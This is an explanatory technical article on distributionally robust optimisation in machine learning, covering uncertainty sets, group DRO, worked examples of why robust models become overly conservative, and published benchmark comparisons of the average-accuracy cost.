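# Why distributionally robust models can be overly conservative, and how the cost in average accuracy can be reduced

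## What does it mean to train a model for the worst case?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses a model, or another decision, that performs as well as possible under the worst probability distribution in a set fixed beforehand. The idea comes from operations research, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Machine learning researchers usually turn to DRO because a model that performs well on average can still fail part of the population. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognisers that are inaccurate for people with minority accents.

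Models trained this way are often called overly conservative. They often predict typical inputs less accurately than ordinary models do, and they sometimes protect against situations that will never arise. Writing out the training problem helps show why these are separate complaints.

### The training problem

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, such as the squared distance between the predicted and the true value. Write $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

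$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

This makes sense if future data come from the distribution that produced the training data. DRO drops that assumption and minimises the highest expected loss over a whole set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

"sup" can be read as "maximum". $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set, also called the ambiguity set. It is often a ball around the training distribution, and the radius limits how far the distributions in the set can be from the training data.

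*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner first commits to a model. A fictitious adversary, or "nature", then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which that model's expected loss is highest. The adversary is only a name for the inner maximisation, but it makes clear that the worst distribution depends on the model. If the model has high loss on one kind of example, the adversary picks a distribution concentrated on those examples.

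In return, the learner gets a guarantee that the model's true expected loss will not exceed the worst-case value found in training, provided the true distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$. Ordinary training selects the model with the lowest loss on a finite sample. That low loss is partly luck, so on average it underestimates the model's true expected loss. Kuhn and his co-authors say that robust methods, by contrast, "under-promise and over-deliver".

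How pessimistic the game is depends on what $\mathcal{Q}$ contains. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between two older methods. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the true distribution, the problem becomes ordinary minimisation of expected loss. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the adversary puts all the probability on the most damaging outcome, so the outcomes' actual probabilities no longer matter. They also note that one can replace the worst-case criterion with a weighted sum of the worst-case and best-case expected losses, though the resulting problem is usually harder to solve.

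### Three kinds of uncertainty set

Most work on robust learning uses one of three constructions, and they allow the adversary quite different moves.

With an **f-divergence ball**, the adversary can only reweight the data. An f-divergence measures how unevenly one distribution reweights another:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$ and $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ scales up or down the probability of a point. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. On a finite training set the game is then simple, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, set it out. The adversary gives each example a non-negative weight, the weights must average one, and the radius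 caps their unevenness. To do the most damage it moves weight from examples with low loss to examples with high loss. It cannot add an example that is missing from the training set.

A **Wasserstein ball** lifts that restriction. Picture two distributions as piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of shovelling one pile into the shape of the other, where moving a grain costs more the further it travels:

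$$W_p(Q,P)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\int \lVert z-z'\rVert^p\,d\pi(z,z')\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $\pi$ ranging over all transport plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. Here the adversary can shift training points a little, or carry a small amount of probability a long way to a place where no data were seen. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) prefers the Wasserstein distance partly for this reason, since a KL ball around the training data excludes every continuous distribution.

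The third construction uses **mixtures of groups** and needs someone to divide the data into groups first. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Of its 4,795 training images only 56 show a waterbird on land, so a model can reach high average accuracy by looking at the background. In group DRO the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, from equal shares to a population made up of one group alone. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and so cannot exceed the largest of them. The problem therefore reduces to

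$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$. The learner needs group labels in training but not afterwards.

Often nobody has recorded the groups. One substitute is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a quantity borrowed from finance: the average loss over the worst-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of examples. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and at $\alpha=0.05$ it is the average over the worst twentieth. Duchi and Namkoong write it as

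$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta;(x,y))-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where the subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The number $\eta$ acts as a threshold, and only losses above it enter the expectation. This is again DRO by reweighting, in a limiting case of the f-divergence ball where the adversary may multiply the weight of an example by at most $1/\alpha$. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains the appeal. A group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data cannot have a higher average loss than the worst fraction $\alpha$ does, so pushing down CVaR limits the loss of every such group, named or not. The limit is loose whenever the worst-scoring examples do not form a group anyone would recognise.

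### Two groups and one number

A small case shows what these definitions do to a model. Suppose the model can predict only a single constant $c$, under squared loss. Group A makes up 90% of cases and always has the value 0. Group B makes up the other 10% and always has the value 1. The loss on A is $c^2$, the loss on B is $(1-c)^2$, and the average loss is

$$0.9\,c^2+0.1\,(1-c)^2=0.09+(c-0.1)^2.$$

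Ordinary training picks $c=0.1$, the overall mean. The average loss is 0.09, but the loss is 0.81 for group B and only 0.01 for group A. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, which is smallest when they are equal, at $c=0.5$. Both groups' losses and the average are then 0.25. This cuts group B's loss by more than two thirds but nearly triples the average loss.

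If the adversary sets group B's share to $q$, the learner's best constant is $q$ and the lowest reachable loss is $q(1-q)$. The adversary chooses $q=0.5$, where that loss is highest, which is why the learner predicts 0.5. Group DRO therefore gives the same result as ordinary training on a population in which the two groups are equally common, although the data contain nine times as many cases of A as of B.

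CVaR gradually reaches the same solution as $\alpha$ decreases, without needing group labels. For $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1, the worst-scoring fraction contains all of group B and some of group A, and the best constant is $0.1/\alpha$.

| Fraction $\alpha$ | Constant chosen | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
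| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first step lowers group B's loss by 0.17 and raises the average loss by 0.01. Later steps raise the average loss far more for each unit of improvement in group B's loss. Duchi and Namkoong prove the general version of this result for any finite number of groups with different means and normally distributed noise. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the estimate moves from the weighted mean of the groups to the point whose greatest distance from any group mean is smallest.

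A Wasserstein ball gives a different answer on the same data. If $p=2$ and the adversary can move values anywhere on the number line, a constant with average loss $L$ has a worst-case loss of $(\sqrt{L}+\varepsilon)^2$ at radius $\varepsilon$. This rises with $L$, so the best constant is still 0.1 at every radius. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, its worst-case loss is 0.49, more than five times its average loss of 0.09, but ordinary training picks the same model, so group B gains nothing. Whether robust training changes a model, and who benefits, therefore depends on how the set allows the data to change.

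### The price of robustness and over-pessimism

The price of robustness is the average accuracy that a robust model gives up compared with an ordinary one. In the two-group example, the price of group DRO, measured in loss, is $0.25-0.09=0.16$. The phrase goes back to 2004 work by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) defines a related "price of ambiguity", which is how much the optimal value worsens, in relative terms, when the uncertainty set has a positive radius. The paper proves that this price never decreases as the radius grows. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) compares the true cost of a robust controller with that of a controller designed with full knowledge of the true distribution. The excess grows at most linearly with the radius for small Wasserstein radii and at most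 quadratically for larger ones.

These quantities can differ because the price of ambiguity compares the optimal values of two optimisation problems, whereas Martin and Belgioioso compare the losses actually incurred. In the Wasserstein version of the example, the optimal value rises from 0.09 to 0.49, but the price of robustness is zero because the model has not changed. A pessimistic guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a model is poor.

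A robust model is overly pessimistic when its uncertainty set includes distributions that will not occur. Whether the extra average loss of 0.16 in the example is justified depends on how far group B's share of the population could shift, which the training data do not show. The constant 0.5 has a lower loss than the constant 0.1 only when group B's share exceeds 30%. If B might become half of all cases, the robust model offers real protection, since its expected loss there would be 0.25, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. If B's share will always stay between 5% and 15%, the extra loss brings no benefit. An uncertainty set limited to that range would lead to the constant 0.15 and raise the average loss by only 0.0025. A better-chosen set can therefore remove most of the extra loss when the original set includes shifts that will not happen. When the feared shift can really happen,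 narrowing the set does not resolve the conflict between the groups.

A set can make a model too conservative because of its shape as well as its size. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate this with three versions of a photograph, each summarised by how many pixels it has at each level of grey. The observed version has lost some contrast, the true one has full contrast, and a third is too dark to make out much detail. The KL divergence from the observed version is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for the dark one. Any KL ball large enough to contain the true image therefore also contains the dark one, and decisions based on that ball hedge against an irrelevant possibility. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the true image, at 30.7, than for the dark one, at 84.0. The two measures order the images differently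 because KL divergence compares the histograms one grey level at a time, without accounting for which levels are close together.

Reweighting has another weakness. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, call its usual form, in which inputs and answers may shift together, "frequently too conservative". It singles out examples with a high observed loss, which can result from random noise alone. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, defend DRO itself. Studying estimation from corrupted data, they attribute its familiar conservatism to the common practice of assuming nothing about the form of the true distribution. Their proofs support this in their own setting, but do not show that a practitioner with a large neural network would know which assumptions to add.

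People call a model conservative because of several different symptoms. The most familiar is lower average accuracy, and Sagawa and colleagues report a drop of roughly one to three percentage points for group DRO with early stopping. The drop alone doesn't show whether worst-case performance improved enough to justify it.

Predictions close to 50% are a clearer sign of over-pessimism. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) tested a Wasserstein version of logistic regression, a standard two-class method, with the radius chosen so that the ball would include the true distribution. On all but one dataset, the resulting classifier gave both classes equal probability, even with 1,000 labelled examples, and its guaranteed performance was no better than a coin toss. Guarantees can also become useless in methods that output a list of possible classes and guarantee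 that the right one is on it, because a list of every class always meets that guarantee. In image tests reported in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the lists grew towards including every class as the allowance for shift increased.

Surprisingly, training for the worst case may not improve accuracy under distribution shift. Hu and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by their worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their error rate on the training distribution, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. The same classifier is therefore best by both measures.

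## How much average accuracy do worst-case models lose?

In most published comparisons, group DRO lowers average accuracy by about four percentage points or less, but results range from a small gain to a loss of nearly ten points. Part of that spread comes from the data and the model. The rest comes from which ordinary model is used as the baseline and how much weight each group has in the average. The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, which later papers still use as a reference, show how much these two choices matter.

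### Three datasets and three ways of training

In each dataset, the correct label usually occurs with another attribute, and each combination of label and attribute forms a group. Waterbirds has four groups, and its 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, labeled by whether their hair is blond or dark. The attribute is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictory pairs often contain a word such as "never" or "nobody", so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Splitting each label by the presence of such words gives six groups. The smallest is 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first.

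The team fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model, both already trained on other data. Their group DRO algorithm gives every group a weight. At each training step, it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then scales each example's influence on the model by its group's weight. Training with group DRO takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

They compared the two objectives under three training regimes. The first used standard settings and continued until the models classified nearly every training example correctly. The second used a penalty on large parameter values 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, which kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. The third stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the text. Stronger penalties did not help BERT, so MultiNLI has no entry for the second regime.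 All figures below are test accuracies in per cent.

| Regime | Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
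| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, group DRO barely lowers average accuracy, because a model with almost no training loss is near-optimal for both the average and worst-group objectives. It also improves worst-group accuracy little on CelebA and MultiNLI. A model has to fit some groups better than others only when the regularization penalty or early stopping leaves some training loss, and the results of group DRO and standard training then diverge.

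### The baseline changes the answer

With early stopping, group DRO loses 0.6 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI, while worst-group accuracy rises by 79.3, 63.3 and 11.7 points respectively.

On Waterbirds, comparing early-stopped models understates how much average accuracy group DRO loses. The ordinary model had an average accuracy of 93.8% after a single pass through the data, but full training raises it to 97.3%, which is 4.1 points above early-stopped group DRO. Comparing models with equal regularisation (the penalty or early stopping) isolates the effect of the objective. But someone deciding whether to use group DRO would otherwise have used the best ordinary model, so the 4.1-point gap is closer to what they would give up for robustness.

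With the strong penalty, group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 0.9 points higher than ordinary training's and only 0.7 points below the best ordinary model's. A robust model can have higher average accuracy because ordinary training minimises average loss plus the penalty, not the number of mistakes. On CelebA, ordinary training reaches its highest average accuracy, 95.8%, with the strong penalty, and group DRO is 2.3 points lower.

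Sagawa and colleagues also ran a wider search over penalties, training lengths and, for group DRO, an adjustment for group size described below. They stopped each run where worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. They included a simpler alternative that draws training examples from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Average: ordinary | Average: equal sampling | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: group DRO |
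|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Here group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. Equal sampling lowers it just as much on CelebA and slightly more on MultiNLI, where it also lowers worst-group accuracy. So much of the drop in average accuracy seems to come from giving rare groups more weight, whether or not the training uses a worst-case objective.

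These figures also show how large a shift would have to be before the robust model became the better choice. Suppose a fraction $s$ of future cases all come from the group where the ordinary model does worst, and the rest follow the training distribution. If group DRO costs $p$ points on average and gains $g$ points on the worst group, it is ahead once $sg>(1-s)p$, that is, once

$$s>\frac{p}{p+g}.$$

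For the tuned models, this break-even share is 11% on Waterbirds, 5% on CelebA and 11% on MultiNLI. The true thresholds may be lower, since group DRO may do better on that group than on its own worst group. If shifts that large cannot happen, the loss in average accuracy provides no protection.

### The group adjustment

Even a well-regularised model does worse on new examples than on its training examples, and the drop is largest for small groups. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Group DRO compares groups by their training losses, which understate the small group's loss on new examples.

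Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding to each group's training loss a term that shrinks with the group's size $n_g$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the distribution of the training examples in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant that the practitioner tunes. On Waterbirds, $C=2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. With this value, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.03 to that of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Training must therefore push the small group's actual loss about 0.23 below the large group's to make the two adjusted losses equal. The term would have no effect on ordinary training, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

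On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.4%. At $C=4$, the Waterbirds model overcompensated, doing better on small groups by doing worse on large ones.

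Much of the loss in average accuracy on Waterbirds therefore comes from the adjustment, which is meant to improve poor worst-group performance on new data. Compared with the best ordinary model, unadjusted group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.7. The adjustment raises worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points and lowers average accuracy by another 2.9, so returns diminish, as they did in the two-group example.

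### How the average weights the groups

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear against their usual background. In the test set only half do, so that there are enough rare combinations to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore computed accuracy for each group separately and averaged the results using the groups' shares of the training data, which gives the mismatched birds 5% of the weight.

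The choice of weights can change which model has the higher average accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 99% of birds against the usual background and 70% of the others, while a robust model is right on 94% and 91%. With training weights, the ordinary model averages 97.6% and the robust model 93.9%. With test-set weights, the ordinary model averages 84.5% and the robust model 92.5%. Training weights are the right ones for measuring the average accuracy lost to robustness, because that loss concerns data like the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses training weights.

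The average is also insensitive to accuracy in rare groups. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% adds only about 0.35 points to the average. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found a similar contrast when balancing the classes in four datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Except for discarding data to equalise the classes, the balancing methods changed average accuracy only modestly and worst-group accuracy much more.

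Some papers use "average" to mean the mean of the group accuracies, with each group counted equally whatever its size. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) does this in a study of training under differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its data. On a CelebA task of predicting gender, its worst-group method raised the lowest group accuracy from 16.7% to 64.4% and the average from 67.8% to 75.9%, compared with standard private training. The higher average does not necessarily mean higher accuracy over all examples. On bank fraud data, standard private training produced a model that labelled almost everything as legitimate, and its average was 50.0%. If the groups were weighted by how common fraud is, the same model's accuracy would have been roughly the share of legitimate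 cases.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 do not show that the loss in average accuracy is generally shrinking, and some contain no new measurements. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports the same group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI as the tuned comparison above. It adds CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless, where group DRO reaches 89.9% accuracy on average and 70.0% on the worst group.

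*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) gives a more informative comparison of the methods, using two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The experiments leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small classifier on top of it. One of the datasets is MetaShift, where the task is to distinguish cats from dogs, and the cats appear mostly indoors.

Results on medical data are more mixed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for chest X-rays (CheXpert), a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome (GRACE) and intensive-care records (MIMIC-IV). The paper combines its own runs with figures from earlier publications, so the CheXpert result may predate the paper. The table gives the change from ordinary training to group DRO, and the last column applies the break-even formula.

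| Model and data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 93.5 → 83.8 | 7.9 → 75.1 | 13% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CelebA | 94.7 → 89.5 | 11.9 → 84.1 | 7% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, MetaShift | 94.4 → 87.3 | 75.4 → 83.2 | 48% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 97.6 → 96.4 | 65.9 → 90.8 | 5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CelebA | 94.7 → 91.2 | 28.3 → 88.3 | 6% |
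| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaShift | 96.7 → 97.4 | 84.6 → 93.9 | none needed |
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 88.6 → 78.9 | 41.7 → 74.5 | 23% |
| Small neural network, GRACE | 95.1 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 90.8 | lower on both |
| Small neural network, MIMIC-IV | 80.0 → 79.3 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 15% |

CLIP's stronger ViT-L/14 version loses much less average accuracy than its ResNet-50 version, probably because its features separate the bird from the background better, so a simple classifier can work for all groups. ViT-L/14 also loses less than the tuned ResNet-50 in the older experiments of Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds (1.2 points against 3.5), but it loses more on CelebA (3.5 against 2.0). Its worst-group accuracies on the two datasets (90.8% and 88.3%) are almost the same as those of the older model (91.4% and 88.9%). The comparison is rough because Sagawa and colleagues retrained the whole network.

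On GRACE, group DRO has lower average and worst-group accuracy than the ordinary model. That model was already 93.3% accurate on its worst group, so there was little room to improve.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that group DRO lowered the average score on six of seven image datasets, by at most 1.3 points. On five of those six, it also lowered the worst group's score. On the sixth, Waterbirds, the worst group gained a quarter of a point. Both scores rose on the seventh dataset, a set of skin images called Fitz17k.

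The study differs so much from the older results partly because Tan and colleagues tuned the ordinary models extensively and chose those that came closest to the best observed performance on every group. Another reason is that they defined groups by the sensitive attribute alone, rather than by the attribute and the label together. On Waterbirds, this gives only two groups, land backgrounds and water backgrounds. Most test birds in both groups are landbirds, which can hide errors on waterbirds. The ordinary model's worst group then scores 84.2%, compared with 63.7% in the older tuned comparison, so a worst-case method has much less to correct.

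The same method can also lose more accuracy on one dataset than on another. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to two versions of a small dataset called Squares. On the symmetric version, the original model misclassified nearly all minority examples. Group DRO got about half of them right, but accuracy on the majority groups fell. On the other version, it corrected the predictions for many minority examples, and accuracy on the majority groups stayed high.

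Newer base models sometimes have higher worst-group accuracy even without robust training. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for DeBERTa-v3 than for the older BERT. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large image-and-text model, on Waterbirds without training it for the task. It scored 92.4% on average and 91.3% on the worse background, well above the ordinary model they had trained. But when asked to recognise wavy hair in CelebA, it scored only 68.8% on average and 66.0% on the worse group, compared with 86.6% and 83.8% for the trained model.

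### Language models

There is less evidence for language models, and studies rarely report it as a pair of accuracies. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians by purpose, such as giving information or sharing a decision. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds. Pooled over the whole test set, F1 depends mostly on common labels, much as average accuracy does. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered F1 by an average of 1.9 points for broad categories and 1.6 for finer ones.

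The paper's variant of group DRO gives extra weight to groups that stay difficult over many steps and never reduces the weight of easy ones. It raised F1 at all four model sizes, and it cut the average group loss by 21.3% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% relative to standard group DRO. The variant therefore reduces the loss of average performance, but it does not help judge which shifts in the mix of messages are realistic. The training set held only 448 messages, so gains this large may not carry over to larger tasks.

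Group DRO can also be used without changing the model. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) uses it to assign weights to system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's question. This improved worst-case quality across groups and quality measures, while average quality hardly changed.

Both average and worst-group accuracy improved in the reinforcement learning experiments in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The method groups mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them, and gives more weight to groups with high loss. Average accuracy on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, rose from 50.6% to 63.2% for the smallest model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the largest.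 In a separate test on MATH problems, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. The paper's explanation is that a model learns little from further attempts at problems it already solves, so shifting effort to harder ones loses little. The benchmark scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may overstate the method's performance. Because the groups change as the model improves, the method also doesn't protect any fixed part of the population, whereas group DRO protects waterbirds on land.

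## How large must the uncertainty set be, and what goes wrong when it is too large?

Group DRO has no radius to set, because the groups fix the uncertainty set. A ball around the training data needs a radius, which limits how far the adversary can shift the distribution. The classical rule makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. On most real datasets, this requires a radius so large that the robust model gives every case a probability of 50%. A much smaller ball is enough for a guarantee about future data from the same population, but it offers little protection if the population changes.

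### A ball that contains the true distribution

If the radius is large enough that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution with probability $1-\eta$, then the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss with at least that probability. Kuhn and colleagues note that this bound does not depend on how complex the loss or the set of models is.

The radius comes from a theorem that Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin published in 2015. For data with $d$ dimensions and a large enough number $N$ of examples, it is

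$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how rare extreme values are. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, used the theorem to derive guarantees for a classifier. They had to assume that extreme values are very rare. They concede that this is restrictive, but see no way around it for a radius fixed before anyone has seen the data.

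Above two dimensions, the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data. That is about 4 times at $d=2$, 1,024 times at $d=10$ and about a billion times at $d=30$. This rate is essentially the best possible. To turn the training data into the true distribution, the probability on the training points has to be spread over every place where new cases can appear. On average, it must move at least as far as a new case lies from its nearest training case. With 30 independent, normally distributed features of unit variance, that distance is about 6 for 20 training cases and still about 5.5 for 100.

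The formula also has a problem that Guo (2026) raises in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*: it gives the same radius for easy and difficult data, as long as the sample size, dimension, confidence level and tail constants are the same. For f-divergence balls, the rule is available only when the true distribution is discrete.

### How a large radius flattens a classifier

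Logistic regression shows what such a radius does to a model. The method gives label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, the probability $1/(1+e^{-y\langle\beta,x\rangle})$, where $\beta$ is a vector of weights on the features. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\langle\beta,x\rangle})$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and his co-authors proved that if the adversary may move features but not labels, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball ($p=1$) of radius $\varepsilon$ is

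$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle}\big)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\beta\rVert_*.$$

When the transport cost is Euclidean distance, the dual norm $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ is the Euclidean length of $\beta$. Moving a case by one unit raises its loss by at most $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$, and the adversary may move cases by $\varepsilon$ on average. Robust training is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

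Now take a single feature. Half the cases lie at $x=+1$ and have label $+1$, and the other half lie at $x=-1$ and have label $-1$. Then $yx=1$ for every case, and the objective is

$$J(\beta)=\log(1+e^{-\beta})+\varepsilon|\beta|,\qquad J'(\beta)=\varepsilon-\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}\quad\text{for }\beta>0.$$

The fraction equals $\tfrac12$ at $\beta=0$ and falls as $\beta$ grows, so if $\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12$, the slope is positive for every positive weight. Negative weights raise both terms of $J$, so the minimum is at $\beta=0$. The model then gives each class a probability of 50% in every case, even though a single feature separates the classes perfectly. For a smaller radius, the slope reaches zero at $\beta=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where the model gives the correct class a probability of $1-\varepsilon$.

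The last column below gives the radius at which the trained model's worst-case loss reaches 0.69, the loss of answering 50% every time.

| Training radius | Weight | Probability of the correct class | Average loss | Radius at which the worst case equals a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
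| 0.5 or more | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | any |

The model picks the right class at every training radius below 0.5, so its accuracy stays at 100% until the weight reaches zero. Its confidence falls before then, which accuracy alone does not show.

This collapse is over-pessimistic because the distributions that cause it are implausible. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary can move one case in a thousand by 500 units, although the two classes lie only 2 units apart. A model with weight 1 has an average loss of 0.31 on the training data and 0.81 on that distribution, which is worse than a coin toss. The zero-weight model avoids this loss but is useless on the data that actually occur.

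Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider the convenient assumption of fixed labels untenable in most applications. Their general version lets the adversary flip a label, which counts as moving the data point a distance $\kappa$. In the one-feature example, any $\kappa$ below 1 makes the model collapse at a smaller radius, $\kappa/2$. That radius is large enough for the adversary to flip half the labels, after which the feature carries no information about the class.

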